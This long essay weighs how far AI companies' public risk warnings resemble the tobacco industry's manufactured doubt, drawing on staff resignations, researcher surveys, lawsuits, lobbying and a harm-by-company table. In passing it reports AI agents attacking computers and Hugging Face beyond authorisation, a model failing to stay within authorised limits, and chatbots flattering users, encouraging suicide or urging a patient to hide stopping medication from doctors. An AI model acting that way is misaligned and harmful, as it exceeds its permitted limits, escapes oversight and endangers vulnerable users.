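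An early statement shows where a belief came from, but people can have new reasons for repeating it later. In the same 2015 essay, Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He had no AI company to favour at the time, but by the end of the year he had one, and he could easily count it among those that regulation should speed up.

Altman has also described the danger differently to different audiences. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted his line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Two weeks later Altman signed the public statement on extinction.

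### What people gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement terms, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. OpenAI soon dropped the terms, so his refusal may have cost him nothing, but he couldn't have known that at the time. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon also gave up money when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two more months and left with some of their shares as well.

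Coxon said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he still holds shares in OpenAI, which might benefit if his warnings make AI look powerful. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which seems an unlikely way to promote it. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but it isn't evidence of misconduct, because he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

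An employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is weaker evidence, because signing a letter doesn't mean giving up a salary or shares. But it shows that employees were using the phrase two months before Amodei put it in the title of his essay.

The companies themselves have accepted delays. OpenAI said in August 2026, before its wider pause in September, that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

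Delay is expensive for companies growing this fast. But OpenAI's agents had been attacking other people's computers, which would have given even a company with no views on extinction good reason to stop. Anthropic's postponement of its next model in November looks more voluntary, but it was relatively cheap because the company had two newly released models to sell.

### Researchers with less to gain

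AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

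In one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, so the result is representative only if the others hold similar views. The 760 or so respondents who answered 10% or more make up less than 4% of those invited. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey would exaggerate how common the worry is.

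AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection with figures from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. People who were already worried about AI therefore can't have produced that median, and they probably didn't produce the later one either.

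The answers are still rough guesses. The respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. People whose combined forecast shifts by 56 years between two such similar questions are unlikely to have precise views about extinction.

They also worry about other things. In the same survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The AI Impacts respondents' concerns also did not lead them to agree on one policy. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

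Alexander concludes that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have never worked at one. The survey can't establish this, because AI Impacts thinks it under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who now publish less at the venues it sampled. The academics also have some stake in AI, since company money is common in computer science departments. But few would get rich from a share listing, and many think the risk is serious anyway.

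Other polls give similar results. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

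The best-known independent experts Alexander cites are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Alexander says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he left in 2023. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton now says a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. LeCun runs an AI company and isn't worried, so having a stake in the industry doesn't reliably lead people to issue warnings.

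### What they said in private

The closest thing in AI to the tobacco industry's internal files is the record of Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its origins as a non-profit. The trial in spring 2026 revealed emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The early emails roughly match what the founders said in public about the danger of AI. In May 2015, three months after his essay, Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both the fear of AI and the reason for building it anyway predate OpenAI.

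OpenAI's public and private statements differed more clearly on openness. The company had promised to share its research with the world. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the technology got closer, though sharing everything helped with recruitment for now. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself against Musk. The public had a misleading picture of the company's plans, but Sutskever took the danger more seriously in private than the company did in public.

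The most embarrassing documents are about money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in his journal about wanting $1 billion and called the non-profit mission "a lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*. The judge cited the entries when she refused to dismiss the case. Brockman testified in court that the mission had always been his first goal, SecurityWeek reports. The journal is a good reason to doubt what he says about his motives, but it doesn't show that he thought AI was safe while telling people it was dangerous.

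The trial added little on extinction because the judge cut that argument short, according to TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. The trial record also deals largely with OpenAI's early years, so it can't settle the question for Google, Meta or Anthropic.

Coxon claims that executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, while "the same people express fear privately". If he is right, this counts against the marketing theory, since a company that used fear to sell its product would sound more frightened in public than in private. But it would also mean that the companies are telling the public less than they believe about a danger, as the cigarette companies did.

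Coxon gave no names and published no messages. At Anthropic, at least, the gap seems small. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%. Salon, which quotes him, mistakenly places him at OpenAI. Reynolds' lawyers are unlikely to have let a senior Reynolds scientist say anything comparable about cigarettes.

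### What the companies did

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge matters most in a close race, when it is hardest to keep, and that is the situation in which Anthropic exempted itself. Anthropic can reply that a careful company that stops alone lets a careless one win. But that was equally true when it first made the pledge in 2023, and the pledge had helped its reputation for more than two years.

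Development has also sped up. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Amodei told CNBC that the company was like a driver who had been going at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and might choose 90 for safety. That would still be 50% faster than before.

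On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", the Hindustan Times reported. After February, a promise like this needs watching, and the listing made it more expensive to keep. Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion by that afternoon. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledge isn't binding. If he does so and nearly all his wealth is in Anthropic, he will keep about $4.5 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price will still cost him about $450 million.

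Anthropic's employees own shares too. A researcher who decides next year that the company should stop may have far more to lose by saying so than Coxon did, and may find it harder to reach that conclusion.

### Believing in the danger and building anyway

In a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in September, Amodei's character explained, "We do not condone what we are doing." The joke works because people treat two separate beliefs as one. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that their own company should build it.

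Coxon tried to explain how his colleagues reconciled their warnings with their work, in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they thought that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

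This reasoning can be sound, depending on what joining the race does to everyone else. Suppose that a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one 10%, and that the careful one, if it joins, has an even chance of getting there first. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that its joining makes the race more hurried and multiplies everybody's risk by k. Then:

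risk if the careful company joins = k × (½ × 10% + ½ × 20%) = k × 15%

Without the careful company, the risk is 20%. Joining therefore helps only if the extra hurry raises everyone's risk by less than about a third (k below about 1.33), and beyond that it makes things worse. A person can sincerely believe the 10% and 20% figures and still be wrong about k. Employees have a strong interest in believing that k is low, and the survey of 1,580 researchers did not measure it.

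Current and former staff disagree about this step much more than about the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises interviews with 12 of them, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance at about 50%. He thinks the companies exaggerate how far they are trapped in a race and could stop on their own. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

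Employees who agree with Irving don't run the company. Its board and executives decide when to train the next model, and since November Anthropic's shareholders have had a say in choosing them. Staff have some power because they can leak, resign or refuse work, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. But a company's policy can't be inferred from its researchers' private fears.

### How a company ends up with sincere staff

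A company can build a staff of sincere believers through hiring, without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 AI researchers, 500 of whom think AI could cause a catastrophe. Of those 500, 100 think the best response is to build it first at a careful company. If only these 100 apply to such a company, everyone it hires will sincerely hold both beliefs, even though 900 of the 1,000 researchers reject at least one of them.

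Departures make the remaining staff more uniform in their views. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and left when he decided it was racing too. Jeffrey Ladish, another former Anthropic employee, told Palisade he had left because AI development needs real government oversight. The staff who agreed with the company stayed, and some of them presumably became managers who hire people like themselves. A company that dismissed the danger could end up with equally sincere sceptics in the same way.

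So when nearly everyone at a company agrees that it should keep building, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The Palisade interviews have a similar problem. Palisade found people through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented. The wider survey is better evidence about the danger, because AI Impacts didn't choose respondents for their opinions.

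### The sincere doubters

The physicists in *Merchants of Doubt* would have done well on several tests of sincerity. Oreskes and Conway argue that they were fierce anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. They had formed their political views during the Cold War, long before oil companies had reason to dispute climate science. One of them, Fred Singer, co-wrote a 1994 report that attacked the evidence on second-hand smoke. The report warned that unless people limited the government's role in regulating dangers, there would be no limit to how much it could control their lives.

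Tobacco money supported that report, but the industry probably didn't have to pay Singer to distrust regulators. It only had to find him and help more people hear what he already thought. His sincerity may have made him more useful, since someone who believes what he says is more convincing and doesn't leave memos that contradict it.

These physicists believed that regulation was the greater danger, which suited the cigarette and oil companies. Some AI researchers believe instead that AI might kill everyone, which is awkward for a company that wants to avoid regulation. But the belief that a careful company must reach superintelligence first is about as convenient for Anthropic as Singer's politics were for Philip Morris, however sincerely people hold it.

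### Does sincerity make it worse?

A company that believes its warnings and continues anyway may deserve more blame than one that has never thought about the danger. Salon compares Amodei to someone who sends a cable car down a steep San Francisco hill without knowing what is on the track. If the car hit people, we would blame the person who sent it.

Lawyers could use the same argument. People who sued tobacco companies needed decades to prove what the companies had known. After a disaster caused by AI, a lawyer could start by quoting Amodei's essays to show that the danger was known. In many American states, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a known danger.

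However, what the company knew has to match the harm that occurred. An executive's statement that AI could end humanity doesn't prove the company knew its chatbot was giving a teenager dangerous advice. The public warnings would matter most in court after a large-scale disaster that left people alive to sue, such as an attack by AI agents that shut down hospitals.

Defenders of the AI companies reply that these companies state the danger openly, whereas cigarette makers deceived people about a risk and so took away their chance to avoid it. Once warned, the public can demand laws and graduates can refuse jobs at the companies. This is a good reply to a charge of fraud, and American courts have drawn a similar line. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal law on cigarette labels blocked many failure-to-warn claims against cigarette makers, but that fraud claims could go ahead.

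The sincerity of staff warnings is a weaker defence against a charge of recklessness than against one of deception. Smokers who read the label could quit, but people can't escape an AI catastrophe by cancelling a subscription. The public can respond only through governments, so the defence depends on companies not obstructing governments that try to act. An AI company could also one day tell a jury, as tobacco companies did, that everyone had always known about the danger, and in its case the claim would be true.

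### Sincerity and the comparison

The difference passes the first test, at least for belief in the danger. Amodei's fears are older than his company, some people have given up money because of their fears, and many researchers with little to gain share them. The evidence is much weaker for the belief that one's own company should build the technology anyway, because hiring, departures and shareholdings all favor that belief among staff.

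Staff members' belief in their own warnings fails the second test. Many tobacco officials in 1953 were sincere, and so were most of the physicists, but the tobacco and oil industries still manufactured doubt.

Staff sincerity mostly fails the third test too, since doubt delays regulation whether or not the speaker believes it. Sincere staff would make it difficult for a company to deny the dangers they warn about. If Anthropic started telling Congress that extinction was a fantasy, Hubinger and many of his colleagues would probably object in public. They may be less of an obstacle to a campaign about other harms. A researcher who expects superintelligence by 2030 might sincerely think that worries about teenagers and chatbots are overblown, and a company that wanted to dispute those worries could have that researcher speak for it.

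## For which harms and which companies does the comparison still hold?

The tobacco comparison has to be judged separately for each harm and each company. Sam Altman was warning about human extinction from AI before OpenAI existed. In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told a California court that ChatGPT had not caused the death of a 16-year-old who had talked to it about suicide for months. Both claims may be right, but they point to opposite answers on whether "the AI industry" denies "AI risk".

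### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses the company and Altman personally of deceiving the public about ChatGPT and endangering its users. The suit, whose claims are still unproven, has ten counts, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. They include negligence and strict liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful.

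Uthmeier says OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable. He cites social media posts assuring parents that it is safe for teenagers, advertisements in which it helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". He says the advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Much of this is ordinary advertising exaggeration. The posts about teenagers are more serious because parents may have relied on them, and Uthmeier alleges that the free version didn't check users' ages.

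His main evidence that OpenAI knew of the dangers is this:

- In 2023 OpenAI wrote in its technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes.
- In spring 2024 OpenAI allegedly moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release and tested it for one week instead of months. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time.
- In April 2025 OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous", a fault that researchers call sycophancy.
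- Altman has talked about extinction since 2015, and has said he keeps guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks.

OpenAI published the technical report and the admission about sycophancy itself, so neither is much like a memo that a tobacco company kept secret. Altman's remarks about extinction have little to do with harm to chatbot users.

The allegation about rushed testing is closest to the tobacco record, but even this comparison mixes two kinds of harm. The team that called its work "squeezed" was testing for catastrophic risks, and even with six months, it could have missed harms such as a chatbot flattering a lonely user every night.

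Uthmeier alleges everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but can't yet vouch for. He draws heavily on journalism and on testimony from Musk's lawsuit. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* points out that internal messages could change the case, if the court makes OpenAI hand them over and they show that its leaders understood the risks before release.

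Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, considers it already beyond dispute that OpenAI knew its models were sycophantic before it sold them widely (*It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, 2026). That is probably true, but the problem was publicly known. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers published a paper that found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including Anthropic's own. A company that sells a product with a published fault may be negligent, but it isn't hiding the fault from other scientists. It could still be hiding the fault from parents, few of whom read machine-learning papers.

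AI companies can also know what a particular customer is doing with the product, which no cigarette maker could. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged attacker in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada months beforehand. Meyer writes that alarmed staff recommended intervening and that the company decided not to. OpenAI later agreed to change how it works with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). The accusation that OpenAI failed to report a dangerous person is grave, but it has little to do with disputing science.

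On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent approval and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, among other things. In support, he cited Altman's own calls for a slower pace, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards. In mid-November Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as under deliberation, with no event after the motion.

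### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it cut him off from his family, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. If so, OpenAI had a record of the danger on its computers, though employees may not have seen it.

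OpenAI answered on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. TechSpot reported that the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product.

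The case has moved slowly. A San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others on 30 January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and in August another judge was still approving the families' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Families keep suing. Seven more suits followed in November 2025 (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025), and Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced another three on 16 October 2026.

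### Do the companies dispute the cause or the responsibility?

Cigarette makers spent decades denying that smoking causes cancer in anybody, which lawyers call general causation. They could also deny that smoking had caused a particular person's cancer, which is specific causation. OpenAI denies specific causation in its answer in Raine. Defendants in wrongful death cases often do so, and sometimes they are right.

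Relative risk can connect the two questions. If it is R, the share of cases among a product's users that the product causes is:

share = (R − 1) ÷ R

Heavy smokers get lung cancer roughly 20 times as often as people who never smoked, so smoking accounts for about 95% of their cases (19 in 20). Some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as the point where a product is more likely than not the cause, because the product then accounts for half the cases among its users. Researchers have no comparable estimate for chatbots and suicide. To get one, they would have to follow many distressed people, both those who use chatbots and those who don't, and account for the possibility that people in worse trouble talk to chatbots more.

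Unlike smokers' families, the Raines have a transcript, so a jury can read what ChatGPT wrote to Adam and judge whether it made things worse. The jury will also see the messages telling him to seek help, and will have to decide how much weight to give a hundred such messages if other messages encouraged him.

OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University cases is quite different. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025, allegedly after asking ChatGPT about guns and crowds, and victims' families sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI said that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that it isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't legally a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families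 amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

These arguments are about responsibility. No experiment could settle whether software counts as a product, so OpenAI doesn't need scientists to cast doubt on anything. If the courts accept that software isn't a product, that will protect the company better than doubt protected the tobacco industry, because a family could prove that a chatbot caused a death and still lose a product liability claim.

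Courts haven't been very receptive so far. In a similar case against Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play characters, a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The Next Web reports that Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, settled five cases in January 2026. Settlements compensate families without a finding about what caused the harm, and they usually keep the companies' files out of court.

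In April, another federal judge refused to throw out a suit over a murder-suicide in which ChatGPT had allegedly fed a man's delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had argued that the suit duplicated one in state court. The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and urged her to keep it from her doctors. OpenAI's spokesman gave yet another answer, saying that she had used a model the company had since discontinued. OpenAI withdrew the model from its consumer app the day after she died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The withdrawal may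 protect other patients, but it is irrelevant to what caused her death. OpenAI had not yet answered the suit in court.

Her parents' lawyers also point to OpenAI's published rulebook for its models, which makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives lower authority to the guidance against giving regulated medical advice. They suggest that OpenAI could have protected patients as strictly as publishers. A less damning explanation is that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT ordinary health questions every week, and a strict ban would block many useful answers. But OpenAI could have written a firm rule only for questions about stopping a prescribed seizure drug, which aren't ordinary health questions.

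### What OpenAI published about its users

In October 2025, a month before its answer in Raine, OpenAI published an estimate that 1.2 million users a week showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the same time, it reported that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also reported that in a set of difficult test conversations about suicide, its newest model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

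OpenAI both defined good behaviour and ran the test. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so the 91% pass rate is less exact than it looks. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people would also be wrong, because the company chose unusually hard conversations for the test.

Around one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with 800 million weekly users will have many users who do, whether or not it harms them. Some may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call someone.

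OpenAI staff also worked with the MIT Media Lab to study whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier, in an experiment in which 981 people used it for four weeks. Uthmeier cites the study against the company because participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it for longer.

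On suicidal thinking, OpenAI is therefore open about the total but contests individual cases. A company that wanted the public to think chatbots were harmless would be unlikely to have published the 1.2 million figure. But the figures don't help a family prove its case, and only OpenAI holds the records that could show how distressed users fare over time. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has paid outside scientists to deny that chatbots can worsen suicidal thinking, whereas cigarette makers paid for research that avoided the subject of smoking.

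Meta gives more grounds for suspicion. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules show that Meta permitted these conversations, but not that it knew children were being harmed.

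Meta's experts also disputed the evidence at the March 2026 trial over addictive social media. The Next Web reports that juries in New Mexico and California returned verdicts of $375 million and $6 million that month in cases over social media and minors. Those cases were about feeds and recommendations, not chatbots, but Meta has already used this defence for one product that teenagers use and may well use it for another.

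### Jobs, copyright and energy

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push American unemployment to 10–20%. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise from 4% to 10% would put some 10 million more people out of work. Nothing like that has happened. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

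Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, so he may yet be right. But he predicted more harm than independent data show so far, which is the opposite of what cigarette makers did. This harm also implies a useful capability, so an employer who hears that AI can replace junior staff may want to buy it. Altman similarly said in July 2025 that customer support jobs would be "totally, totally gone". Later that year Wired reported OpenAI's alleged reluctance to publish unfavourable economic research, so a company that publicly predicts job losses may still be reluctant to publish research on them.

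On copyright, OpenAI has disputed evidence more directly. The New York Times sued it in December 2023 and gave the court passages of its articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that this "regurgitation" was "a rare bug" and that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) later tested models that anyone can download, but not ChatGPT. One of Meta's models had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time, but most of the books tested were memorised much less. OpenAI's description of regurgitation as "rare" may therefore be true of books in general but quite wrong about a famous one.

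Lawsuits have also forced companies to disclose internal files. In a case that authors brought against Meta, filings unsealed in January 2025 included a memo about the company's use of "a dataset we know to be pirated". The memo's writer worried that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators. The memo closely resembles the tobacco record because it shows both private knowledge and a motive for silence. Meta still won on the main question that June, because the authors had given the judge too little evidence that the training hurt sales of their books. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over its pirated copies of books.

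A company can make the harm from its energy use look small without saying anything false. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. It also reported that its data centres used 30.8 million megawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2020. A billion such prompts a day would use about 88,000 megawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of the 2024 total. The per-prompt figure doesn't include training, video or anything else the data centres do. Google did publish both figures, so readers can compare them.

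Altman was blunter in February 2026. He called claims that ChatGPT uses gallons of water per question "totally insane", though he conceded that concern about AI's total energy use was fair. He chose an exaggerated claim to attack, but his concession goes further than anything the tobacco companies admitted in the 1950s.

### Who argues that catastrophic risk is exaggerated?

Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Early advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities. These attacks did not depend on any argument about AI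 risk, and voters who saw them might not have learned that the group opposed him because of AI.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the danger isn't real because AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone. This is a bad argument, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't alive either, and they pursued a goal that nobody had authorized. He also suggested that some people who warn about AI stand to profit from regulation, but the same concern applies to him, since his firm stands to profit from a lack of it.

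Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and its interests resemble a cigarette maker's more than Anthropic's do. It gains when everybody builds more AI, and limits on training or chip exports reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, including his forecast about jobs. In January 2026 Huang complained that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He may believe everything he said, but a warning can do damage and still be true, and he offered little evidence about the risk itself.

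Meta has changed its position. In July 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, told the BBC that existing models were "quite stupid" and that the gravest warnings concerned systems that didn't exist. He had a point about the models of 2023. Two years later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released freely. Meta has also funded its own political groups. By contrast, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

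Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. That is less than a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. Tobacco offers a partial precedent for a company backing stricter regulation of its own industry. From about 2000 Philip Morris supported federal regulation of cigarettes, and smaller rivals complained that the law Congress passed in 2009 would protect the market leader. By then, though, the long fight over whether smoking causes cancer was over.

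We can't judge from this spending whether the sceptics are wrong. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has argued for years that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, won't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world and can't plan properly. He also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives as they improve it. Hinton and Bengio answer that a capable system might resist human control as a means to almost any goal, even if it has no wish to dominate.

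Other scientists can examine these claims, and the rapid progress of language models has already made the first harder to defend. LeCun also made that claim while working at Meta, which was spending billions on language models. A paid sceptic would have chosen an argument that suited the company better. But a lobbyist can still quote a sincere scientist, as Baum warned in 2018, and Meta benefited from LeCun's reassurance about extinction whatever he said about its products. The fair response is to judge his arguments on their merits and ask separately who is paying to spread them.

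The table below sorts the record by harm and company. "Warning" means that the company or one of its leaders has publicly acknowledged the harm. "Silence" means that the company reportedly kept relevant findings or conduct to itself, and "dispute" means that it contested the harm or the evidence for it. Some companies have done more than one of these. A dispute may be honest, and "too little to judge" does not mean that the company did nothing wrong. The comparison with tobacco is most plausible where a company has an interest in denying the harm and the record shows silence or dispute, as with Meta's chatbots and its use of pirated books, and least plausible for Anthropic on catastrophe.

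| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to chatbot users | Warning (its October 2025 figures); dispute (Claims Journal) | Warning (its 2023 paper on sycophancy) | Too little to judge | Silence (Reuters, 2025) | Too little to judge |
| Job losses | Warning (Altman, July 2025); alleged silence (Wired) | Warning (Amodei to Axios) | Too little to judge | Too little to judge | Dispute (Huang, June 2025) |
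| Copyright | Dispute (its January 2024 reply to the New York Times) | Too little to judge | Too little to judge | Silence (court filings, January 2025) | Too little to judge |
| Energy and water use | Warning on energy, dispute on water (Altman, February 2026) | Too little to judge | Warning (its own electricity figures) | Too little to judge | Too little to judge |
| Catastrophe | Warning (Altman, 2015) | Warning (its S-1) | Warning (Hassabis, 2023) | Dispute (Clegg, 2023); later warning (Zuckerberg, 2025) | Dispute (Huang, January 2026) |
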